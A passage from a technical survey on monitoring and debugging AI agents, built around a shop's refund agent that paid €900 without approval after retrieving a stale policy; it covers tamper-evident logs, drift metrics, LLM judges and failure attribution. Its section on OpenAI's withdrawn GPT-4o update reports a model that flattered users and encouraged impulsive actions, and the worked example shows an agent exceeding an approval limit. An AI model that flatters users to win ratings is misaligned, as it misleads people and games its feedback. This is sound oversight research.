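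The refund would be one of the easier cases, since the policy search came just before the refund request. When the cause is further back, the later steps still carry its effects, as they did with the customer's message. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids this by changing a step and rerunning the agent from there, so that the later steps can change too.

### Predictive models and training data

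The shop might also use a predictive model that scores refund requests for fraud, based on the amount, the age of the account and the number of earlier refunds. Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a score. An analyst can't just delete a number, so she might replace it with a typical value and run the model again. If changing the account's age from two days to two years lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.35, the age contributed heavily, at least compared with a two-year-old account. Liu and colleagues treat context attribution as a special case of feature attribution, and duplicated information makes contributions harder to detect in both. If the model also receives the number of past orders, which is low for most new accounts, changing either input alone may barely move the score. Yuan and colleagues describe this problem as a known weakness of explanations based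 on removal.

An output can also come from something the model learned in training. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers apply the same idea to training data, asking how the output would change if one document had been missing. Retraining a large model for each document would cost far too much, so they estimate the effect from the finished model. A shop that rents its model usually has neither the training data nor the model's internals, but it can still test whether the context accounts for the output. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) divides each positive fall in log-probability by the total of those falls to get each source's share. It counts a source as support if its share is at least 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of sources, and otherwise attributes the content mainly to the model's own knowledge. With the two sources in the shop's table,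 version 7 has 98% of the total and passes the 50% threshold. The customer's message has 2%, so the rule would treat its content as something the model already knew. But the model could not have learned about her order in training, so a low share is weak evidence of where the content came from.

### Logs that reveal tampering

All these methods assume that nobody has altered the record. The shop could have a reason to do so if a regulator or a customer's lawyer asked for it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same code. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

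*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash and ‖ means joining the two. Suppose record 5 contains the €900 refund. If someone later changes 900 to 90, the record no longer matches *h₅*. Replacing *h₅* makes *h₆* wrong, so every later hash in the log would have to be replaced too. Deleting or reordering records in the middle also breaks the chain.

An intact chain shows that the records match their final hash, but not that they were true when the software wrote them or that the software recorded every event. The earlier comparison with the payment provider's file found three refunds missing from the shop's traces, and their absence would leave no gap in the chain. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this by sending every action through one control program, which checks it and adds it to a hash chain. The paper's guarantees hold only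 if no action can take another route, so only the control program holds the credentials needed to act. The shop could likewise give the password for its payment system only to the program that keeps the log.

The chain also doesn't protect against whoever keeps it. The shop could change the €900, recompute every later hash and present a log that passes all checks. It could also cut off the last few records, since the shorter chain would still be valid. To limit this, the shop can send its latest hash to an outside auditor every night. Any later change to the records covered by that hash would produce a hash that differs from the auditor's, but the shop could still alter the current day's records before sending the next one. Such protection seems to be rare in practice. Wang and colleagues found no mention of protection against tampering in the published descriptions of the tracing systems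 they reviewed.

A hash chain can also conflict with the deletion of personal data. If the records contain customers' messages, deleting a message after 30 days makes it impossible to verify that record. If the shop instead stores the messages elsewhere and puts only their hashes in the log, it can still verify the chain after deleting a message. Short entries such as phone numbers need a random value added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible number and see which one matches. The shop should store that value with the message and delete both together.

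## Measuring live quality and detecting change

The shop can use a trustworthy log to explain the €900 refund, but it also needs to know whether its agent makes more mistakes than it did last month. To measure that directly, it would need the right answer for each decision, and NIST's survey noted that these answers are often late or missing. Banks face the same delay with models that predict whether customers will default on a loan. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that expects five of 100 new customers to default within a year and must wait a year to check.

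The shop may get some answers sooner through complaints, but these are a biased sample, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may write in, while one who wrongly receives €900 has no reason to. Operators therefore watch the inputs for change, have a second model score some of the outputs, and ask people to check a smaller number.

### Measuring drift in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is the most widely used measure of input drift in credit scoring. The operator sorts a quantity into bins, records each bin's share of cases in a baseline period, and compares those shares with live ones:

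PSI = Σ (live − baseline) × ln(live / baseline)

Suppose the shop sorts refund requests by amount:

| Amount requested | Baseline share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| €50 to €200 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Above €200 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

No bin's contribution can be negative, so a rise in one bin never cancels a fall in another. The customary thresholds come from Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change in the population, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. By this rule the shop has seen no substantial change, although the share of requests that need a person's approval has grown by half.

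The thresholds have a weak basis. Yurdakul and Naranjo point out in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that people use them without reference to how often they give false alarms or miss real changes. Both rates depend on the number of cases and bins. With three bins and a well-established baseline, chance alone pushes the PSI above roughly 6/*n* on one day in twenty, where *n* is the number of live cases. This level is 0.12 for 50 requests and 0.006 for 1,000. The shop's PSI of 0.063 would be unremarkable on 50 requests but a clear sign of change on 1,000.

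*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows that a fixed threshold can raise many false alarms on small samples. Singh drew daily batches from an unchanged dataset with 14 features for 30 days, so every alarm was false. With a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 cases a day, on 12 days at 150 and on fewer than two at 200. He used only one dataset, and his tables conflict with his text on whether a stricter significance level reduced false alarms for the other methods, so his ranking of methods needs confirmation. The PSI also becomes infinite when a bin is empty in one period but not in the other. In a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, this happened to an attribute whose distribution had not changed.

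Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough data they detect trivial changes. In another of the researchers' examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the change is statistically significant on a standard test. The researchers suggest also reporting the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the shop it is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, so a tenth of requests have moved to a different bin. To choose a PSI threshold for its own volume, the shop can repeatedly simulate a day's requests from the baseline shares and see how high the PSI goes by chance.

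### When drift and accuracy diverge

Even a well-chosen threshold detects only data drift, a change in the inputs. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) makes the usual distinction between this and concept drift, a change in the relation between an input and its correct answer. Either kind of drift can occur without the other.

In the credit simulation, the researchers shifted one attribute towards lower-risk customers and another towards higher-risk ones. The PSI for the second attribute reached 0.20, yet the average default rate only fell from 9.9% to 9.7%. Large input changes can therefore barely change the overall result, although a steady average doesn't prove that the model stayed accurate for each customer. At the shop, a sale on socks might fill the queue with small, simple refunds that the agent handles well.

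The reverse case, where decisions become wrong while the inputs stay the same, is more dangerous. Some of the agent's decisions became wrong on the day version 9 replaced version 7, but no input measure would have changed, because customers asked for the same refunds as the day before and the search returned the same document. Du Pisanie's group gives a similar example from debt collection, where rising prices can reduce customers' ability to pay before any attribute in the model changes.

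Without correct answers, a monitor of input drift can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, as *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) illustrates with a model that predicts which customers will leave. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by measuring how much predictive models disagree on the new data, and they report few false alarms on harmless shifts, including in hospital data. But models that all learned the old refund policy would presumably still agree with one another, so this method wouldn't reveal the change to version 9 either. The shop needs some way to judge the decisions themselves.

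### Scoring a sample with an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output. The shop could give it a random sample of runs each day and ask whether each refund followed the policy. The judge would need a copy of version 9, since the run doesn't contain one.

How well judges agree with people depends heavily on the task. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched human graders on 90% to 93% of answers to knowledge questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested a task closer to the shop's, deciding whether a response breaks a stated rule. Its judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%). *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tested the vaguer task of choosing the better of two AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with experts 68% of the time and experts agreed with each other only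 58% of the time, though the comparison used just ten pairs of reports. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, also found large differences between tasks.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 96% of refunds are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 96% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

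Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that approves everything has *pₒ* = *pₑ* = 0.96, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Kappa was 0.82 to 0.88 for the knowledge questions and 0.71 for the rule violations.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026. On a benchmark of human preferences between chat answers, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but part of the gap may arise because the 85% leaves out cases that people scored as ties, while kappa apparently includes them. The other results are a reason not to choose a judge by its reputation. One model ranked fifth on the preference benchmark and twentieth on another that tests objective correctness.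 Two judges gave almost identical verdicts when asked again but clearly favored answers in one position (first or second), so a judge can be consistent and still wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that repeating a judgment several times reduces random variation but not systematic bias.

For monitoring, the shop cares most about recall, the share of real violations that the judge catches. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured recall for a deployed food-ordering agent on software-generated test conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, but the automatic pass-or-fail verdict failed none of them.

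The judge had detected more than this result suggests. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". Those scores didn't affect the final verdict either. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The result is therefore good evidence that a company should test every step from the judge's finding to the alert, though it reveals little about how much language models can detect. The shop's form would need a separate line for whether the policy now in force allows the refund.

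### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge that makes known kinds of mistakes can still give a usable failure rate. Its sensitivity is its recall, and its specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it passes. Suppose these are 0.80 and 0.95, and 40 of 1,000 runs are real failures. The judge flags 32 of the 40 and, wrongly, 48 of the 960 acceptable runs. That makes 80 flags, or 8%, which is twice the true rate. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 works backwards from the flags:

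true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

The shop has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have also labeled, and small errors in these estimates can greatly change the result. If the specificity were really 0.92, the same 8% would mean no failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. With 100 labeled failures and 100 labeled acceptable runs, the margin on the shop's 4% is about six percentage points either way, too wide to be very informative. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all runs are acceptable. Labeling 1,000 acceptable runs instead of 100 would cut the margin to about three points.

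The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee's group shows that the method still works when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that they can also depend on which model wrote the output. It measures the judge's quality by the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers but only 0.18 on another's. In the paper's case study, reusing one model's error rates for the other led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. If the shop changes the model behind its agent, it should measure its judge's error rates again.

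When the observed rate is very low, the formula can give a negative result. If the shop's judge flagged 3% of runs, the corrected rate would be −2.7%, a sign that the estimated specificity is too low or the sample is too small. Zhang and colleagues note that when a check flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate, so someone has to look at the runs.

### Setting an alert limit

A failure rate varies from day to day by chance, so an alert needs a limit above the normal range. Suppose 2% of runs normally fail and the shop can check 1,000 a day without error. The standard error, the typical size of the random variation, is

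√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.44%

A common limit is three standard errors above the normal rate, here 2% + 3 × 0.44% = 3.3%. This limit produces about one false alarm a year for a single measure, so a company that watches fifty such measures would get one every week or two.

The drawback is low sensitivity to moderate changes. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the shop will see about 30 failures a day, and the count will exceed the limit of 33 on only about one day in four. A limit of two standard errors would catch the rise on about six days in ten, but would also raise a false alarm about once a month.

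The shop is much less likely to detect a rise in failures if it relies on a judge's verdicts instead of perfect checks. At the sensitivity and specificity above, a rise in true failures from 2% to 3% increases the share of flagged runs only from 6.5% to 7.25%. False flags also make that share vary more, and a limit of three standard errors would catch the rise on about one day in forty.

### Detecting smaller changes

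Pooling several days reduces the random variation. Over a week of 7,000 perfectly checked runs, the standard error falls to 0.17% and the limit to 2.5%. A lasting rise to 3% would almost always exceed that limit. But the shop might wait a week for the alert, so it should also keep the daily limit to catch sudden jumps.

A cumulative test, often called CUSUM, doesn't have to wait for the end of a fixed period. It keeps a running total of how far each day's failures exceed a reference value, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The shop could use 25 as its reference, halfway between the normal 20 failures and the 30 it wants to detect, and raise an alarm when the total passes 15:

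| Day | Failures | Excess over 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 29 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 32 | 7 | 17: alarm |

None of these days would have crossed the daily limit of 33. *KAISEN* (2026) tests a monitor of this kind on differences in how well clinical risk models serve two groups of patients. The monitor caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, but also raised 27 false alarms. The paper recommends no default setting and advises operators to decide in advance how many false alarms they can accept, then set the limit using data from their own patients. That advice applies to the shop too, because one bad document can make many runs fail in a day, and the simple formula for the standard error then understates the normal variation.

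A test designed for a single look will eventually give a false alarm if someone uses it to check a running result every day. "Anytime-valid" tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes one for models that predict probabilities. This test can also raise an alarm when the predictions improve, so someone has to check whether they got better or worse.

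When the shop itself changes something, such as the prompt or the model, it can send a small random share of customers to the new version and the rest to the old one. Both versions then face the same season, sale and mix of customers, so an outside change is less likely to be mistaken for a fault in the new version. If the new version gets 100 of the 1,000 daily requests and fails on 3% of them instead of 2%, it causes one extra failure a day rather than the ten it would cause if it handled every request. The small share also slows the comparison, and after two weeks the expected difference would be only about two and a half standard errors. The comparison would not show a worse outcome that the shop doesn't measure.

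### Auditing unflagged runs

Reviewers usually look at the runs that a check has flagged, so they learn how many alarms are false but not how many violations the check missed. To estimate the number of missed violations, the operator has to have people read a random sample of unflagged runs.

Suppose reviewers read 300 unflagged runs and find no violation. If the true rate among unflagged runs were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases. A single violation would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

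An audit can find no failures even when the judge misses many of them. The judge in the earlier example missed 8 failures, which were a fifth of the total and 0.87% of the 920 unflagged runs. An audit of 300 such runs would find two or three on average, but about one audit in fourteen would find none. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures. At five minutes each, reading them takes 250 hours, compared with 25 hours for 300.

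The shop can use those hours better by auditing its riskiest runs more heavily. If only 2% of runs issue a refund, a random sample of 300 will contain about six refunds, so it makes sense to sample refunds separately. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every violation they read, so they need the full trace and, like the judge, the policy in force.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

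In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

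OpenAI had run the kinds of checks this section describes. Its tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of its expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before release measured it, and the company had not told its testers to look for it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

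The users' approval was especially weak evidence here. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had held sycophancy in check, and it acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The trial on live users relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in it. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction, since few customers would give the agent a bad rating for giving them €900 they weren't owed.

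OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the trial results look good. This account is the company's own early assessment, and it published no figures for outsiders to check how strong each signal was.

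## Finding the cause of a failure

An alert may show the shop that its agent is making more mistakes than last month, but an engineer still has to find out why. If the mistakes are spread over thousands of runs, she compares groups of runs and looks for what changed. If a single run has cost the shop €900, she reads its trace and looks for the step that went wrong.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

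In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

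| Fault | Began | Effect | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | Worse answers | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From September 4 |
| A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
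| A compiler bug in the code that picks the next word | August 25 or 26 (the account gives both) | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 to 12 |

The faults hit different models on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause. The routing fault was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it, while other users noticed nothing. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spreads requests over its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the staff did not immediately connect them with the change.

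An average can hide a fault like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of ordinary answers fail and 20% of misrouted ones do. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate is 0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 20% = 2.14%, below the 3.3% alert limit in the shop's example. If 16% are misrouted, the rate is 4.9%. Comparing the two types of server would show 20% against 2% from the first day. But only about eight of 1,000 randomly chosen answers would come from the wrong servers, so the company would have to sample each type separately.

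Anthropic's tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Any company that follows OpenTelemetry's advice to restrict access to message content will face the same trade-off between privacy and easier debugging.

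The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely next word when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely words. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests. The symptoms also changed depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

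Anthropic withdrew the change from Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the compiler bug there. Withdrawing a change can also test whether it caused the failure, as long as nothing else changes at the same time. On September 4, Anthropic began to fix the routing and also withdrew the faulty code from Haiku 3.5. A fall in total complaints after that date could not have shown which fix had worked, but a separate count for each model might have.

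Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken systems, and it promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and said it would build tools for investigating users' reports without giving up their privacy. This account comes from Anthropic itself and doesn't include a measure of how much worse the answers became.

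The shop could avoid some of this trouble by keeping a dated list of every change, including changes to documents. The list would include the publication of version 9, even though nobody changed any software that day. If the engineer then groups the failed refunds by the policy version that the search returned, version 7 should stand out.

### The decisive error in one run

To find the cause within a single run, researchers usually rely on a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now imagine replacing the mistake at step *t* with a correct action, leaving everything before it alone and letting the later steps adjust. Call the new run *τ*⁽*ᵗ*⁾. The mistake is decisive if

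*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽*ᵗ*⁾) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive error. The refund run has nine steps, each a model call or a tool call, and five of them matter here.

| Step | Possible correction | Would the run have succeeded? |
|---|---|---|
| 3. The model requests a policy search | None, since the request was reasonable | n/a |
| 4. The search returns version 7 | Return version 9 | Yes, if the agent then asks for approval |
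| 5. The model requests a €900 refund | Ask a person for approval first | Yes |
| 6. The refund tool pays €900 | Refuse to pay without approval | Yes |
| 8. The email tool confirms the refund | Withhold the email | No, the money has gone |

Three corrections would have prevented the payment. The earliest is at step 4, which makes the stale search result the decisive error. The model followed the document it received, so the fault lies in the document index. A better model would probably read version 7 too if the shop left the index unchanged.

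This conclusion depends on the condition in the table. If the agent would have ignored the €200 limit even when given version 9, correcting step 4 would not have prevented the failure, and the decisive error would be at step 5.

The definition also covers only events during the run, but the shop's underlying problem began earlier, when someone left version 7 in the index. In *Agent System Operations* (2026), Wang, Pei and colleagues argue for also considering events before and after the agent carries out its task. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), Raj, Lee and colleagues look for the component at fault instead of the step, and assign each failure to the model, the software around it, the environment or the grader that scored the result. One of their categories, "stale state delivery", seems to fit the refund well.

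### Asking a language model to read the trace

The simplest automatic method is to give a language model the trace and have it name the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of doing this:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole trace and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Bisection:** the judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

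For a trace of 100 steps, the judge answers one question with the first method, up to 100 with the second and about seven with the third. On the refund run, a judge going step by step has no reason to stop at step 4 unless it knows about version 9. A bisecting judge first chooses between steps 1–4 and steps 5–9. The payment and the email are both in the second half, and if the judge chooses that half, it won't look at the search again.

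Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem "downstream contamination". In one example, a browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. It spends the later steps on failed attempts to recover, which can look worse than the click that caused them.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to measure how well judges find the cause of a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work together. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, or about 27 minutes on each, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The judges' highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for naming the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

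Newer methods and stronger models have made those figures out of date. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the raw logs from the larger part of Who&When, 126 runs of automatically generated systems. The model read each log all at once and found the exact step in 46.4% of the runs. According to the same paper, two more elaborate methods from 2025, A2P and RAFFLES, had already reached 47.5% and 51.6% on this part with older models.

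### Tracing dependencies between steps

A graph of which steps used which earlier results can help a judge trace a failure back to its cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draw such a graph and mark the steps that may have broken the task's requirements. The model then traces where each suspicious result came from and how later steps used it. A judge then compares the marked steps and considers whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

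In one example, the agents have to count the films that two rankings share. Step 12 retrieves a table, step 16 compares the rankings, and step 19 reports five shared films, but the right answer is six. The agent at step 16 overlooks *Demon Slayer*, which the table lists in tenth place, and counts the film just below it instead. The table from step 12 is correct, so DeFA attributes the failure to step 16, as the human annotators did.

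The refund run has a similar chain, from the search at step 4 through the request at step 5 to the payment at step 6, but here the source was wrong and the agent used it correctly. The engineer could use a graph to find both steps, but she would need version 9 to tell which one caused the failure.

With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model read each log all at once. Part of the benefit of such methods may come from a clearer layout. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, which adds no information to the log. This alone raised the accuracy of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 21% to 48% on the automatically generated systems, but it raised Opus 5's by only about two points. Their full method, in which one agent builds a graph and another explores it, reached 55.2% with Opus 5.

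On the 58 runs from Who&When's one hand-built system, the full method found the exact step only 29.3% of the time. Combining the two parts gives about 47%, compared with DeFA's 52.7%. The two papers used different models, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

### Checking each step against generated constraints

Another approach is to turn the expected behavior into explicit rules and check every step against them. Deng and colleagues describe a system called AgentRx that gives confirmed violations to a judge, which then identifies the step that caused the failure. In their tests, AgentRx found the exact step in 36% to 40% of the Who&When runs, depending on the model, though Deng and colleagues developed a rival method.

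*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar idea with a workflow that plans trips. A language model writes rules for the step that generates the itinerary. These rules require that the itinerary not be empty, that it come after the travel-guide step, and that it respect the user's budget and schedule. Software checks the actual output against the rules and gives each step a suspicion score. The score is higher for steps that break more rules and for earlier steps, because they can affect more of what follows.

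For the refund run, two useful rules would be:

```
assert retrieved_policy.version == current_policy.version        fails at step 4
assert refund.amount <= 200 or refund.approved_by is not None    fails at step 5
```

The first failure points to the index as the cause, but only if whoever writes the rules knows about version 9. A model that wrote the rules from the run alone would use the €1,000 limit from version 7, and the €900 refund would pass.

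### Changing a step and replaying the run

With the methods so far, an engineer infers the cause from the record. She can also test the suspected cause with a replay of the kind Shah proposed. She would rerun the agent from the search, with version 9 in place of version 7, and see whether it now asks for approval. She would need a dummy payment tool, since otherwise the replay could send the customer another €900.

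A single replay is weak evidence of what caused a failure. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that agents behave differently from run to run, so a developer may not know whether a failure reflects a real defect, chance or something in the environment. Suppose the agent asks for approval in three out of ten replays even when it reads version 7. If it asks in a single replay with version 9, that could easily be luck. Five such replays in a row would happen by luck only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), so they would be good evidence that the change of version made the difference.

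Replays can also produce training data. According to Deng and colleagues, AgenTracer generates labeled examples by replaying runs with changes and by deliberately inserting faults. A small model trained on these examples can diagnose new traces without replaying them. Bakish and colleagues list its accuracy at identifying the exact step at fault as 37% on Who&When's automatically generated systems and 21% on the hand-built one.

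### Comparing failed and successful runs

Spectrum analysis, a method from ordinary software debugging, looks for events that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. A system called FAMAS applies it to agents by repeating a failed task many times. One common measure is the Ochiai score:

score = *f* / √(*F* × *n*)

Here *f* is the number of failed runs that contain the event, *F* is the number of all failed runs, and *n* is the number of all runs that contain the event. Suppose the shop compares 20 refund runs, of which 8 failed:

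| Event | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns version 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 / √(8 × 8) = 0.875 |
| The agent calls issue_refund | 8 | 12 | 8 / √(8 × 20) = 0.63 |
| The customer writes in German | 2 | 3 | 2 / √(8 × 5) = 0.32 |
| The shop pays over €200 without approval | 8 | 0 | 8 / √(8 × 8) = 1 |

The refund tool appears in every failure, but it also appears in every success, so it scores lower than the stale document. The one success with version 7 could be a run with a €40 refund, which both versions allow. The one failure without version 7 could be a run where the agent read version 9 and ignored it.

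The unapproved payment scores highest, but it only describes the failure. The score measures association, so the engineer has to set aside events that define the failure or follow from it. The method also needs variation between runs. If the search had returned version 7 in all 20 runs, the stale document would score 0.63, the same as the refund tool. Repeating the €900 request would probably return version 7 every time, so the shop should compare different requests, or runs from before and after it repaired the index.

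### How much an incomplete trace costs

Who&When's logs contain what the agents produced, but not the full instructions and messages that each one received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of the failure from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, to measure how much the missing information matters.

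The researchers ran three systems on public benchmark tasks. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under a coordinator, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that edits code. A proxy between each system and its language model recorded 380 runs, of which 220 failed. The traces include each step's input and output, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design. Three annotators labeled the responsible component and the decisive step. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

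The researchers then removed parts of the traces and had OpenAI's GPT-4o diagnose the failures. GPT-4o could open any individual step and had the task's correct answer or test results.

| What the judge could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither (outputs only) | 54% | 17% |

Inputs mattered more than metadata, and leaving them out hurt the search for the exact step most. The paper's abstract gives the benefit of full traces as "up to 76%", which is a relative gain. With full traces, the judge found the right step in about 30% of the 220 runs, up from 17%, a difference of about 29 runs.

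The loss probably occurs because outputs record an agent's actions but not the information it received. If the shop's trace omitted the text that the search returned, it would show a policy search followed by a €900 refund, and a judge might well attribute the failure to the model ignoring the €200 limit. OpenTelemetry makes recording both inputs and outputs opt-in, so a default trace of the refund run would contain even less than the least detailed traces in this experiment.

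The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on where the error occurred. In Magentic-One's runs, the judge identified 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of the run, but only 8% of those in the first third. The coordinator's early planning mistakes may not become visible until much later.

Chen and colleagues also tested replay. Their system proposed up to three steps where the mistake might have occurred, reran the agent to each one, changed its input to steer it away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the exact step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more runs. The researchers didn't continue the replays to the end because many of the systems had deeper design problems and might have failed anyway. The replays therefore show only whether a correction helped over the next few steps, and can't show whether the whole run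 would have succeeded.

These figures come from three systems and an old model, and a stronger judge's accuracy might fall by more or less when information is missing. The results also seem to depend on the setup. When GPT-4o read Magentic-One's traces all at once without access to the correct answer, it found the exact step 23% of the time in Chen's tests but only 6% in Nguyen-Thanh's, which used half the traces and may have prepared them differently. Chen's group left AgenTracer and FAMAS out of the comparison because it could not find working code or reproduce their published results.

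### Longer traces

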